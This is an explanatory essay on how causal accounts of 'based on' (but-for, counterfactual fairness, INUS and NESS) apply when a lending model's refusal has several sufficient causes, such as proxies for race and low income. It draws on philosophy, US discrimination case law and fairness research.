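# When a model's decision counts as based on a forbidden feature if several causes were each enough

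## The problem: decisions with more causes than they needed

Many rules forbid basing a decision on certain information. Fair lending law in the United States, for instance, bars a lender from refusing a loan because of the applicant's race. When a statistical model makes the decision, the usual way to test whether a refusal was based on race is to change the suspect input and see whether the decision changes. But the decision may stay the same even though the model used the information. Other inputs may carry the same information and make up for the one that was changed, or the applicant may also have a low income, which would have led to a refusal anyway. Philosophers and lawyers have long disagreed about what "based on" means when an event has more causes than it needed, and machine learning researchers now disagree about it too.

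Suppose a lender's model never receives race, either from the application form or in its training data. It does receive postcode, surname, income and repayment history. Race is the *forbidden information* here, meaning information that a rule bars the decision from using in any form. Postcode and surname are possible *carriers* of race. A carrier is any input, or any component inside the model, that conveys the forbidden information. People also call such inputs *proxies* for race, but they disagree about what makes an input a proxy.

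### Why deleting race does not delete the information

Regulators themselves exploit how much a surname and an address give away. Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026), in *ℓBISG*, describe the standard method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which serves in fair lending enforcement to estimate race where the records leave it out. The method starts from census figures on the racial make-up of each common surname and adjusts them for where the person lives. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) gives the ingredients, which combine by Bayes' rule:

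P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(place | race)

The last term is the share of the whole racial group that lives in that place, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The rule assumes that surname and place are independent within each racial group.

Two weak hints can add up, as in this invented example. Suppose that 40% of people with a certain surname are Black, and that Black people are nine times as likely as other people to live in a certain postcode. The surname alone gives odds of 40 to 60 that a person is Black. Adding the postcode multiplies those odds by nine, which gives 6 to 1, or a probability of about 86%. If 13% of the country is Black, the postcode alone would give only about 57%.

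Surnames are an imperfect guide to race. Black surnames are less distinctive than Hispanic ones because more white people share them. Methods that rely on name lists classify Lee as an Asian name, although most Florida voters called Lee are white or Black. When Chasalow and colleagues assigned each registered voter in Florida to the most likely racial group, they overstated the white share of the electorate by 5.8 percentage points and understated the Black share by 2.2. Despite these errors, the information about race in surnames can affect many decisions.

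A lender's model can arrive at similar arithmetic without anyone intending it, as long as race helps to predict what the model learns to predict. For this reason, few researchers favour *blindness*, the policy of simply withholding the attribute, as Tschantz (2022) observes in *What is Proxy Discrimination?* A learning algorithm can in effect recreate the missing attribute from the remaining ones, sometimes by combining features that each look innocent. The underlying condition is called *redundant encoding*, which means that the same information can be recovered from several features. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) lists it in a catalogue of discriminatory practices, as a successful attack on "fairness through blindness", and points out that such encodings can do harm even when no one has recognised them.

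Deleting a forbidden feature from a model's data may achieve little. *A survey of bias in Machine Learning* (2020) describes an experiment on the Adult data set, a widely used file of census records, in which researchers trained several classifiers to predict income and then retrained them without the gender variable. Accuracy hardly changed, and neither did disparate impact, a measure of how unequally the favourable prediction falls on men and women. The survey's explanation is that the algorithms reconstructed gender from variables correlated with it. That is probably right, but the results alone don't establish it. They would be the same if the remaining variables predicted income for other reasons and merely happened to differ between men and women. Much of the difficulty with "based on" comes from telling these two explanations apart.

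*Distill-and-Compare* (2017) argues that deleting a protected feature also makes bias harder to find and correct, because the bias spreads over all the correlated features instead of staying in one place. According to the paper, deletion mainly benefits the group deploying the model, which can then incorrectly claim that the model is unbiased because it did not use the feature.

### Why training duplicates work

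Common training methods tend to make a model use several redundant inputs rather than just one, which makes the redundancy matter more. Tschantz gives the example of ridge regression, which tends to use every available feature that correlates with the target because it penalizes the sum of the squared weights. Suppose two inputs always agree in the training data and together need a total weight of 1. Putting all the weight on one input gives a penalty of 1² = 1, while splitting it evenly gives (½)² + (½)² = ½, so the training procedure splits it.

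The meaning of the split for a single applicant depends on where the lender sets the cut-off. Suppose two lenders use the same model, which adds ½ to the score for the postcode and ½ for the surname. The more cautious lender refuses anyone who scores 0.4 or more, so either input is enough for a refusal. The other refuses only at 0.8 or more, so a refusal takes both. The weights are the same, but only the more cautious lender's refusals can have more causes than they needed.

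The duplication can go further inside neural networks. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) built a small network to demonstrate this. Given a number from 1 to 15 and an equals sign, the network had to output the number. It had two attention layers, which are the parts that move information from one position in a text to another. During training, the experimenters dropped each layer's contribution at random with probability 0.4, always keeping at least one. Because either layer could be missing, the network learned to copy the number in both. Its last step then worked as an OR gate, so either layer alone was enough. They designed this network to be redundant, so it isn't evidence of how often ordinary training has the same result, although randomly dropping parts of a network during training is a common technique.

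Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, gives a more general reason to expect duplicates. The thousands of neurons in a layer all act as causes at the same time, and some are bound to have similar effects on the next component. If that component saturates, so that its response flattens out once it has enough input, removing one of two similar neurons hardly changes the response. Mueller added that the effects of neurons often add up, in which case each one remains detectable, and that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous surplus causes in a large language model. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) offers indirect evidence from another kind of network, where a third feature from the same biological pathway contributed almost nothing beyond the first two.

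### Two children and a bottle

Philosophers usually discuss surplus causes with a story from Ned Hall. Suzy and Billy each throw a perfectly aimed rock at a bottle, and the bottle shatters. *Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2005) uses the story to show what a causal model must contain, and its notation has become standard.

The notation consists of *structural equations*. Each equation gives the value of one variable in terms of others and stands for one mechanism in the world. Write ST = 1 if Suzy throws, BT = 1 if Billy throws and BS = 1 if the bottle shatters. The simplest model has a single equation:

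BS = ST OR BT

The equals sign works in one direction only, like an assignment in a computer program. Suzy's throw determines what happens to the bottle, but smashing the bottle with a hammer does not make it true that Suzy threw.

An *intervention* sets a variable to a chosen value by replacing its equation with a constant and leaving every other equation unchanged. If we intervene on Suzy's throw by setting ST = 0, then BS = 0 OR 1 = 1, so the bottle still breaks.

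When several features carry the same information, intervening on one of them gives a very different result from observing it. For example, a lending model that uses surname and ignores postcode would often refuse applicants from a mostly Black postcode, because many of them have surnames that lower their scores. But changing the postcode in one of their files, while keeping the surname, would not change the decision. Tschantz explains that conditioning on a feature brings in information about every other feature associated with it, whereas an intervention breaks those associations.

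An intervention applies what lawyers call the *but-for test*, under which X caused Y only if Y would not have happened without X. Neither Suzy's throw nor Billy's passes, because the other throw would have broken the bottle anyway.

There are two ways for this to come about. If both rocks strike at the same instant, the shattering is a case of *overdetermination*: two or more causes operate at once and each alone would have been enough. If Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's sails through the space where the bottle used to be, it is a case of *preemption*: one cause produces the effect and thereby keeps a second, sufficient cause from acting. The one-line equation cannot tell these apart. Halpern and Pearl therefore add two variables, SH for "Suzy's rock hits" and BH for "Billy's rock hits the intact bottle". When Suzy's rock comes first, the equations are:

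- SH = ST
- BH = BT AND NOT SH
- BS = SH OR BH

When both children throw, SH = 1, BH = 0 and BS = 1. If Suzy holds back, BH becomes 1 and the bottle still breaks. For simultaneous hits, the equation for BH simplifies to BH = BT, so BH differs between the two stories, because it is now 1 when both throw. Halpern and Pearl conclude that, in general, nobody can argue that one cause preempted another unless the model has a variable whose value depends on which of them caused the outcome. They compare this to a murder trial in which two people fired and the side on which the bullet entered shows whose shot killed the victim.

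Dyrkolbotn (2017) argues in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* that a theory should treat a potential cause as a real one unless the model contains independent evidence that something blocked it. Billy's miss is such evidence, but the fact that Suzy's throw was enough by itself is not.

### The five lending cases

The same structures turn up in lending. The five small models below serve as test cases for every account of "based on". They use three inputs:

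- P1 = 1 if the applicant's postcode points to the protected racial group.
- P2 = 1 if the applicant's surname does.
- L = 1 if the applicant has a low income.

Each model has two internal components and refuses the loan if at least one of them is active. R1 reads P1, R2 reads P2 and RL reads L. A component has the value 1 when it is active. In the cases here, all the inputs that the model uses are present, with the value 1, and the model refuses the loan.

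| Case | Component equations | In words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | R1 = P1; R2 = P2 | Both proxies push for refusal at once |
| 2 | R1 = P1; R2 = P2 AND NOT R1 | The surname component acts only when the postcode component is silent |
| 3 | R1 = P1; RL = L | A proxy and low income push for refusal at once |
| 4 | R1 = P1; RL = L AND NOT R1 | The income component acts only when the postcode component is silent |
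| 5 | RL = L; R1 = P1 AND NOT RL | The postcode component acts only when the income component is silent |

Case 1 corresponds to the rocks hitting the bottle simultaneously, and case 2 to Suzy's rock hitting it first. Any office that checks applications in stages has a reserve component. If a clerk screens postcodes first and looks up income only for those who pass, the process is an example of case 4. Reversing the order gives case 5. Researchers have also found similar components in language models. Mueller cites "backup heads", which take over when another component fails, as instances of preemption.

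The truth table for cases 1 and 2 lists every combination of inputs, what the components do, and the decision.

| P1 | P2 | Case 1: R1, R2 | Case 2: R1, R2 | Decision in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | **1** | **1, 1** | **1, 0** | **refuse** |
| 1 | 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | refuse |
| 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | lend |

The two models make the same decision in all four rows, so they have the same input-output behaviour. They differ internally only in the row for the applicant in question.

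Cases 3, 4 and 5 follow the same pattern.

| P1 | L | Case 3: R1, RL | Case 4: R1, RL | Case 5: R1, RL | Decision in all three cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | **1** | **1, 1** | **1, 0** | **0, 1** | **refuse** |
| 1 | 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | refuse |
| 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | lend |

Someone who can only submit applications and read the replies cannot tell case 1 from case 2, or cases 3, 4 and 5 from one another, however many applications they send. The variable that Halpern and Pearl require exists, but it is the state of a component inside the model. Different internals can produce the same behaviour outside made-up examples too. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes circuits (the sub-networks responsible for a particular behaviour) that differ in structure but are interchangeable in function.

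*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) gives an example close to case 4. Its fictional Old Boys' Club Bank checks the credit of male applicants and rejects everyone else without a check. Alice, who has bad credit, applies and is rejected. If she had been a man, the bank would have checked her credit and she would have failed. If her credit had been good, the bank would still have rejected her without checking it. The bank rejects anyone who is not a man or who has bad credit, so its decisions have the same truth table as case 3. Its steps follow the order of case 4, with the forbidden trait itself in the place of P1.

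### Two kinds of redundancy

The redundancy in cases 1 and 2 comes from several carriers of the same forbidden information, while in cases 3 to 5 it comes from a lawful reason alongside the forbidden information. The tables show that if every carrier of race is set to 0, the applicant gets the loan in cases 1 and 2 but is still refused in cases 3 to 5 because of the low income.

A tester who changes one input at a time will miss both kinds of case. When the forbidden feature has several carriers, the tester can find them all and change them together, though this may be hard in a large model. That doesn't help when a lawful reason would also have been enough, because even someone with perfect knowledge of the model must still decide whether a lender's refusal can count as based on race if the applicant's income would have led to the same refusal. The answer depends on the purpose of the rule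 against using race.

You can't tell from the equations alone which kind of redundancy is present. Replacing L with P2 in case 3 gives exactly the equations of case 1. The two cases differ only in what the second input means and its legal status. This is also why there are five cases and not six. When one of the components is a lawful reason, it may matter which component is in reserve, so cases 4 and 5 are both needed. Case 2 needs no mirror image, because putting the postcode component in reserve would only swap one carrier of race for another.

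In the five cases, low income is by stipulation only a lawful reason for refusal. But *Distill-and-Compare* names income among the features likely to correlate with race, so in practice it may also act as a proxy. A deployed model may also combine both kinds of redundancy, with two proxies and a low income all favoring the same refusal.

The next sections discuss four competing accounts of "based on" in these cases. On the counterfactual account, the lender used the forbidden information if changing it would have changed the decision. On the sufficiency account, the lender used it if it belonged to a set of conditions that was enough for the decision, even if another such set was also present. On the mediation account, the lender used it if it travelled through the model to the decision, so the answer depends on the state of the model's components. The possession account is the strictest,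 since it treats a decision-maker who has the information as having used it. Later sections cover the dispute over proxies, the experiments that bear on each account, what an auditor can detect, and which standard the law applies.

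## The counterfactual view: the feature was used if changing it would change the decision

The counterfactual account defines "based on" by the but-for test. Anyone who can submit applications to a model can run this test without access to the model's components or a theory of what they do. The account also ties the wrong to a harm, because every applicant whose refusal meets the definition would have received the loan if the feature had been different.

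The counterfactual view has more support among philosophers than any rival. In a survey by PhilPeople (2020), 37% of 892 respondents accepted or leaned towards the view that causes are difference-makers, 23% preferred the view that a cause produces its effect through some process, and 21% thought causation too basic to define in other terms.

Eyer (2021), in *The But-For Theory of Anti-Discrimination Law*, argues that the but-for test should be the core of discrimination law. She says American courts dismiss most discrimination claims under technical rules without asking whether the person would have fared better with a different race or sex. If a mother brought a claim, for example, the court would ask whether her employer would have assumed that a man with small children was uncommitted to his work. Asking this directly would spare claimants from having to identify a particular bad actor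 or a conscious intention, which is an advantage when the decision comes from a statistical model, since a model has no intentions. Eyer herself signed a brief against the but-for standard in 2013, and many of her colleagues still oppose it. Krishnamurthi (2022) replies to her article in *Not the Standard You're Looking For*.

### Lewis's definition and its amendments

The modern philosophical version comes from David Lewis's paper *Causation* (1973). When two distinct events, C and E, both happened, E *causally depends* on C if E would not have happened without C. To judge what would have happened, Lewis considered the possible worlds without C that are most like ours. Intervening on a structural equation serves a similar purpose.

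Lewis saw that a backup cause would defeat this definition, so in the same paper he counted C as a cause of E whenever a chain of dependences links them, even if E does not depend on C directly. In case 4, the postcode component R1 is active and keeps the income component RL silent. Suppose that R1, after silencing RL, passes a message M to the part of the model that makes the decision. M depends on R1, which depends on the postcode. The refusal depends on M because, with RL already silent, the model would have lent without M. The postcode therefore caused the refusal, although changing it would not have changed the decision. In case 5, the same reasoning identifies low income as the cause.

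This amendment requires a tester to look inside the model, and the verdict depends on finding a step like M. If the decision uses R1 directly, removing R1 activates RL, and the chain of dependence breaks. Chains can also connect events that hardly seem related as cause and effect. Suppose an unusual postcode sends an application to a human reviewer, who approves it, but the model would have approved it unaided if the postcode had been ordinary. Once the application is in the reviewer's queue, approval depends on the review, and the review depended on the postcode. The unusual postcode therefore counts as a cause of the approval.

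Chains don't help in cases 1 and 3, where the second component stays active whatever happens to the first. Lewis set such ties aside in 1973 because he had no firm opinion about them. Chains also fail for Suzy and Billy. Billy's rock misses only because Suzy's has already broken the bottle, so until Suzy's rock hit, Billy's could still have broken the bottle instead.

Lewis's *Causation as Influence* (2000) replaces chains of dependence with chains of influence. C *influences* E if a range of changes in whether, when and how C happens would bring about a range of changes in whether, when and how E happens. If Suzy throws a little earlier or harder, the bottle breaks earlier or into different pieces, while small changes to Billy's throw alter nothing. But loan refusals usually don't vary in this way. In the five cases both the postcode input and the decision have only two values, so there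 is nothing to vary beyond what the but-for test already varies. Influence is useful only when a graded quantity, such as a credit score, underlies the decision.

### *Gross*, *Nassar* and *Bostock*

Many American discrimination statutes forbid treating someone worse "because of" a trait. In *Gross v. FBL Financial Services* (2009), Jack Gross alleged that his employer had demoted him because of his age. The Supreme Court held that an employee making such a claim must prove that age was a but-for cause of the employer's decision.

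Four years later, in *Univ. of Tex. Southwestern Med. Ctr. v. Nassar* (2013), the Court voted 5 to 4 to extend the requirement to retaliation, which means punishing an employee for complaining about discrimination. Courthouse News reported that the employee had to show that the retaliation would not have occurred without the employer's wrongful action. The majority declined to apply a weaker test that Congress had written into another part of the same law, which requires only that the trait be a motivating factor.

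The Court presented but-for causation as an old common-law principle. Sperino (2023), in *The Causation Canon*, disputes this history, finding no general presumption in its favour before 2013 and none firmly established until 2020. The but-for test is one of several in the common law of torts, which governs compensation for injuries. In her example of where the test fails, two people shoot a third, and both bullets pierce the heart at the same moment. The test would absolve both shooters, so courts can relax it and ask whether each shot was a "substantial factor" in the death.

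In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), a case about a drug user's death, the Supreme Court required but-for causation "at least where" the dealer's drug was not enough by itself to kill. That wording leaves open what should happen when the drug and something else were each enough.

*Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020) is the Court's fullest treatment of the but-for test in discrimination law. The Court had to decide whether employers who fired workers for being gay or transgender had fired them because of sex. Justice Gorsuch, writing for the majority, imagined a man and a woman who are both attracted to men and are alike in every respect except sex. An employer who fires only the man would have kept him if he had been a woman. His sex is therefore a but-for cause of the firing, even if the employer thinks the reason was his orientation.

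Gorsuch added that an event can have many but-for causes. If a collision happens because one driver ran a red light and the other failed to signal, both errors caused it. One but-for cause is enough to make an employer liable, even if the employer can point to another.

Some lower courts had wrongly read "but-for cause" as "only cause". *The Coming Causation Revolution* (Shu, 2022) describes a nurse whose employer fired her two weeks after she complained of race discrimination. She lost her retaliation case because her file recorded performance problems. The court also refused to let her claim both retaliation and race discrimination, reasoning that any second reason, even an unlawful one, negated the first.

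*Bostock* corrects this mistake but does not deal with redundancy. Gorsuch described the test as an instruction to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". This works for the collision, where each error was necessary. But for the cautious lender who refuses at a score of 0.4, either the postcode or the surname was enough, so changing only one of them would not change the refusal, and neither was a but-for cause.

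### How machine learning researchers apply the test

The simplest version in machine learning is to *flip the attribute*. The tester changes only the entry for race or sex in an applicant's file and runs the model again. This test is useless for a model that never receives the attribute, such as the lender's model in the five cases, because the model's decision cannot change, however much its other inputs reveal about the applicant's race or sex.

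*Counterfactual fairness*, which Kusner and colleagues introduced in 2017, lets the consequences of the change spread. It needs a causal model of how the protected trait affects a person's other features. A decision Ŷ is counterfactually fair to someone with trait A = a and other features X = x if, for every possible decision y and every alternative value a′ of the trait,

P(Ŷ(A←a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

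Here Ŷ(A←a′) is the decision the person would have received if an intervention had set the trait to a′. In words, the chance of each decision must stay the same when the trait and the features that depend on it change.

*Counterfactual Situation Testing* (Alvarez and Ruggieri, 2025) illustrates the three steps of the calculation with an invented bank. A woman with a salary of 35,000 and an account balance of 7,048 applies for a loan, and the bank's model refuses it. *Abduction* uses her file to infer her background factors, which are whatever the causal model leaves unexplained about her salary and balance. *Action* sets her gender to male. *Prediction* keeps her background factors the same and uses the causal model's equations to recalculate her salary as 50,796 and her balance as 13,852. If the bank's model would approve a man with those figures, it is not counterfactually fair to her.

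The counterfactual test depends on the causal model, and Alvarez and Ruggieri acknowledge that nobody can check that model against a known truth. They describe it as an agreed view of the discrimination problem that need not be the correct one. There is also a dispute about what it means to change someone's gender or race at all, which belongs with the question of what makes something a proxy.

*Situation testing* compares real applicants rather than imagined ones. It began as a legal tool, and Thanh and colleagues turned it into a data-mining method in 2011. For each complainant, the tester finds applicants with similar features, some who share the protected trait and some who don't, and compares how the model treated the two groups. Using several of these neighbours guards against a fluke. But in cases 1 and 2, postcode and surname carry the information about race and fix the decision,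 so neighbours who match the complainant on both will get the same refusal whatever their race, and the comparison will miss the effect of those two features.

Alvarez and Ruggieri's own method combines the two ideas. They compare women similar to the complainant with men similar to her counterfactual, so the second group has higher salaries and balances. Suppose the model refuses 9 of the 15 women and 3 of the 15 men. The gap is 40 percentage points, and the tester can put a confidence interval around it. On both synthetic and real data, their method found more cases of discrimination than ordinary situation testing. It also found some where the model was counterfactually fair, because a complainant near the cut-off may get the same decision as her exact counterfactual even though the two comparison groups have different refusal rates. The gap is useful evidence of a pattern, but it is less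 clear that it shows why the model refused her.

### The test on the five cases

If a tester changes only the postcode, the model still refuses the loan in all five cases, because the surname is enough for a refusal in cases 1 and 2 and the low income is enough in cases 3 to 5. Changing only the surname in cases 1 and 2 does not change the decision either. By this test, the model did not use race in any of the five cases.

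By the same test, low income was not used either. If the applicant in case 3 had earned more, the postcode would still have led to a refusal. If the test defines causation, then neither input caused the decision, although nothing else in the model could have. This is as absurd as concluding that nobody broke a shattered bottle.

Defenders can repair the test in several ways, and the table gives the results of two. Its last column assumes that the model adds up its active components to get a score and refuses the loan if the score is at least 1.

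| Case | Change postcode only | Change every carrier of race | Score before and after changing postcode only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | refuse | lend | 2 → 1 |
| 2 | refuse | lend | 1 → 1 |
| 3 | refuse | refuse | 2 → 1 |
| 4 | refuse | refuse | 1 → 1 |
| 5 | refuse | refuse | 1 → 1 |

### Changing every carrier together

The most natural repair is to ask whether the decision depends on the information, rather than on one input. Bavli (2018), in *Counterfactual Causation*, argues that the paradox of multiple sufficient causes is only apparent, and analyses it with the potential outcomes framework from statistics, which defines a treatment's effect as the difference between the outcome with the treatment and the outcome without it.

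Under this framework, the tester must specify both sides of the comparison. In case 1, removing the postcode has no effect while the surname remains, but it changes the decision once the surname is gone. Removing both also changes the decision. These results do not conflict, because they come from different comparisons. A rule against using race in any form is most naturally tested by removing both.

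Changing all the carriers gives the right verdict in cases 1 and 2. Counterfactual fairness does this automatically if its causal model has race affecting both postcode and surname, since changing race then changes both. A tester without such a model has to find the carriers, and missing one can lead to the wrong verdict. If three inputs each carry enough information for a refusal, changing only two of them doesn't change the decision.

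Changing too much is just as bad. If the tester also changes the applicant's income, the model lends in all five cases, and race seems to have mattered even where income alone caused the refusal. Irrelevant inputs can also be included: if changing postcode and surname reverses a decision, so does changing postcode, surname and shoe size when the model ignores shoe size. To find which inputs mattered, the tester has to look for a smallest set of changes that reverses the decision. Case 2 is still a problem, because its smallest set includes the surname even though the surname component was inactive.

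In cases 3 to 5, the repair fails even if the tester finds every carrier, because the low income would still lead to a denial. Counterfactual fairness can avoid this result only if its causal model also has race affecting income. But then a lender who looked only at income could fail the test, and the test would be about how the applicant came to be poor rather than what the lender used.

### Measuring the score

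A tester might instead look at the score behind the decision, where Lewis's notion of influence can apply. In case 3, removing the postcode lowers the score from 2 to 1. The applicant still doesn't get the loan, but the lower score shows that the postcode contributed. This works because the two components are added together. If the score were the larger of the two, it would stay at 1 and the tester would find no change.

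The choice of scale can also hide an effect. Many models add up evidence in *log-odds*, the logarithm of the odds. Suppose a model starts from log-odds of −3 in favour of refusal, and postcode and surname each add 6. With both inputs present, the log-odds are 9 and the probability of refusal is 99.99%. Removing the postcode lowers the log-odds to 3, but the probability only to 95.3%. Removing the surname as well lowers the log-odds to −3 and the probability to 4.7%. Each removal lowers the log-odds by 6, but the first lowers the probability by less than 5 percentage points and the second by more than 90.

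The repair fails when there is a reserve component, even if effects add up. In cases 2 and 4, the reserve becomes active as soon as the postcode component stops, so the total stays at 1. Experimenters who remove components inside neural networks have to account for the same compensation.

The repair also has the opposite fault of counting too many features. In a model with hundreds of inputs, changing almost any one of them shifts the score slightly. If any shift counts, nearly every decision is based on nearly every input. To avoid this, a tester must set a minimum size for the shift, which the counterfactual account does not supply.

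### Testing many applicants

Causes that occur together for one applicant may occur separately for others. Suppose that 450 of a lender's applicants have a postcode that points to the protected group, and 400 of them also have low incomes. If the lender uses any of the models in cases 3 to 5, changing the postcode reverses the refusals of all 50 applicants without low incomes and none of the other 400. This shows that the model can refuse people because of their postcode.

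This is strong evidence against the model as a policy, and it may be enough for a regulator. The test shows what the model would do with other people's applications, but it shows very little about the decision on any one of the 400 applicants, because cases 3, 4 and 5 give the same results in any population, whichever component was active for that applicant.

Sometimes everyone in the data who has one proxy also has the other, so the tester must invent applicants who have only one. A model may behave oddly on combinations absent from its training data, so its decisions about invented applicants may not reveal much about how it treats real people.

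### How ordinary readers take "because of"

The Supreme Court defends the but-for test partly as the ordinary meaning of "because of". *Ordinary Causation* (Macleod, 2019) tested that claim on a nationally representative sample of nearly 1,500 jury-eligible people. Each person read a short story modelled on a case in which the Court had required but-for causation, then answered a question about what caused the outcome. The story based on *Gross* asked whether an employer had fired someone "because of" age, when age and one other reason could both have played a part.

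Marcia McCormick explains in a review for Jotwell that each story had four versions, which Macleod assigned at random. The versions differed in whether the improper reason was necessary for the outcome and whether it was sufficient. The table shows these versions as lending decisions. The lender refuses anyone with at least 1 point, and the applicant has both the suspect postcode and a low income.

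| Role of the improper reason | Points for postcode | Points for low income | But-for cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary and sufficient | 1 | 0 | yes |
| Necessary but not sufficient | ½ | ½ | yes |
| Sufficient but not necessary | 1 | 1 | no |
| Neither | ½ | 1 | no |

A sizeable majority called the improper reason a cause even when it was not a but-for cause, including when it was neither necessary nor sufficient. Whether the reason was sufficient affected the answers much more than whether it was necessary. People's moral preferences also depended on whether it was sufficient. The Court's reading therefore doesn't seem to match how most people use the phrase, and McCormick reports that the "substantial factor" test came closest. Those who disagreed with the majority were just as sure that theirs was the only correct reading, which may help explain how judges can find the matter obvious.

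People's answers shifted with small changes in the causal wording even when the employer's conduct was highly blameworthy, so they were at least attending to the language and not simply expressing blame. The results may not carry over to models, because the stories were about people with motives. A reader may conclude that an employer who disliked older workers acted on that dislike, but has no such clue when judging a credit model.

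Before the Court decided *Bostock*, Macleod ran further survey experiments on firings for sexual orientation and transgender status, which he reports in *Finding Original Public Meaning* (2021). Most respondents considered such a firing to be "because of" the employee's sex, according to an abstract of his *Because of Sex*. So ordinary usage supports the outcome the Court reached in *Bostock* with the but-for test, but gives little support to the test as a general requirement.

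Surveys are relevant to this dispute because the Court appealed to ordinary meaning, but they cannot settle what the law should be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Jurisprudence* (2025) notes that few researchers in the field think the law should simply adopt lay concepts, and that several have concluded it should reject them.

### The reply that no difference means no loss

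A defender of the but-for test can argue from the purpose of compensation rather than from ordinary language. Robertson (2009) sets out the traditional view that any weaker standard imposes liability without causation. Weigand (2019), in *Tort Law—The Wrongful Demise of But For Causation*, begins with legal scholar Dan Dobbs's remark that the substantial factor test is less a test than an incantation.

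Damages are meant to put people where they would have been without the wrong. In cases 3 to 5, the applicant would still have been refused for low income if their postcode had revealed nothing about race. Paying them the value of the loan would leave them better off than an equally poor applicant of another race, who would get neither the loan nor the money. On this view, the applicant suffered no wrong that calls for compensation if the feature made no difference to the decision.

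A defender of this reply can hold both shooters liable and still deny compensation in case 3. Both shooters acted wrongfully, and the victim would have lived if neither had fired, whereas a low income is a lawful reason for refusing a loan. Case 1 is more like the shooting, because the applicant would have got the loan without the information about race. A defender who changes one proxy at a time will miss this loss, so the reply is sound only if the defender changes all the features that carry information about race together.

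The argument is also about what the lender owes a particular applicant. But a regulator who wants the lender to stop screening by postcode does not need to find anyone who lost money, so it still matters to the regulator whether postcode contributed to refusals that low income would have produced anyway.

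## The sufficiency view: the feature was used if it belonged to a set of conditions that was enough

In case 3, the postcode and the low income were each enough for a refusal, so neither caused it under the but-for test. On the sufficiency account, a condition is a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions that were present and together enough for the outcome, even if the outcome would have happened without it. The postcode and the low income each form such a set alone, so on this account the lender used both.

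### From INUS to NESS

Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, starts from a house fire that experts blame on a short circuit. The short circuit was not necessary for a fire, because an overturned oil stove could also have started one. It was not sufficient either, because a fire also needed flammable material nearby and no sprinkler in the right spot. The short circuit and these other conditions were enough together, but the other conditions were not enough without the short circuit. Mackie called the short circuit an *INUS condition*, meaning an **i**nsufficient but **n**ecessary part of a set of conditions that was itself **u**nnecessary but **s**ufficient for the fire.

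More exactly, A is an INUS condition of a result P if and only if there are some X and Y such that

(A AND X) OR Y

is necessary and sufficient for P, while neither A nor X is sufficient alone. X is the rest of the set that contains A, and Y covers all the other ways of getting P. If A is enough without any X, as the postcode is in case 3, Mackie calls it "at least" an INUS condition.

Someone who says that A caused P is usually also claiming that A and X were both present and that every sufficient condition that does not include A was absent. The last requirement rules out most overdetermined outcomes. In one of Mackie's examples, lightning strikes a barn full of straw just as a tramp throws a burning cigarette into the same spot. Neither the lightning nor the cigarette meets the requirement. Mackie accepted this because people hesitate to call either one the cause, but he added that we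 are free to adopt a rule under which both are.

Mackie did recognise a factor as a cause if it belongs to every sufficient condition present. Suppose a cricket team's wicket-keeper, who is also a good batsman, gets injured. He cannot bat, his substitute drops a vital catch, and either failure would have lost the match. The injury caused the defeat because it led to both failures. Case 1 has the same form if we consider the information the inputs carry rather than the inputs themselves. Neither the postcode nor the surname belongs to both sufficient conditions, but information about race does. In case 3, it belongs to only one. Mackie's account therefore suggests that race caused the refusal in case 1 but not in case 3.

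The legal scholars H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré had set out a similar idea in *Causation in the Law* (1959). West, in *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law*, describes their test as largely identical to the *NESS test* that Richard Wright later made famous. In *Causation in Tort Law* (1985), Wright called a cause a necessary element of a sufficient set, or NESS. Under his test, X caused Y if some set of conditions that actually existed beforehand was sufficient for Y, and X was necessary for that set to be sufficient.

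Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, point out that Wright dropped the requirement that no other sufficient set be present. Wright and Puppe (2024), in *Causation*, call the result a test of weak necessity and strong sufficiency. The necessity is weak because the cause only has to be necessary for the set to be sufficient.

A cause can pass the test without being enough by itself. Suppose five people each put one drop of poison in a cup of coffee, and three drops are fatal. No single drop was necessary or enough. But any drop forms a fatal set with two of the others, and those two alone would not have killed, so all five drops count as causes. A lending model works the same way if five weak proxies for race each add one point and the lender refuses anyone with three or more.

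### Two fires and one house

In the standard example from tort law, two people carelessly start fires in different places, and the fires merge and destroy a house that either would have destroyed alone. Neither fire was a but-for cause. If that meant the owner could recover nothing, each person would escape liability only because someone else had been careless too. Under the NESS test, the first fire was a cause because it completed a set of conditions, including dry timber and the absence of rain, that was enough to burn the house down. The second fire was a cause for the same reason. Fumerton and Kress list *Anderson v. Minneapolis* (1920) and *Kingston v. Chicago* (1927), two American railway cases about merging fires, among the legal examples of overdetermination.

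The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (2010), an influential summary of American law quoted in Bavli's *Cause and Effect in Antidiscrimination Law* (2021), includes a simplified version of the test. If each of several acts would have been a factual cause of the harm at the same time without the others, the rule treats them all as factual causes. This wording covers the two fires but not the five drops of poison, none of which would have killed alone. An official comment discusses causes that are sufficient only in combination.

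Suppose lightning started the second fire. The result of the NESS test is the same for the person who started the first, because it doesn't depend on whether the other cause was wrongful. Two careless fires correspond to case 1, where both inputs carry forbidden information, and a careless fire and lightning correspond to case 3, where one reason is lawful. Under the test, the postcode is a cause of the refusal in both cases.

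This does not settle who should pay. In *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes*, Wright (2021) separates natural causation from legal responsibility and final liability. Someone who thinks the applicant in case 3 lost nothing can therefore accept that the lender used race and still object to damages.

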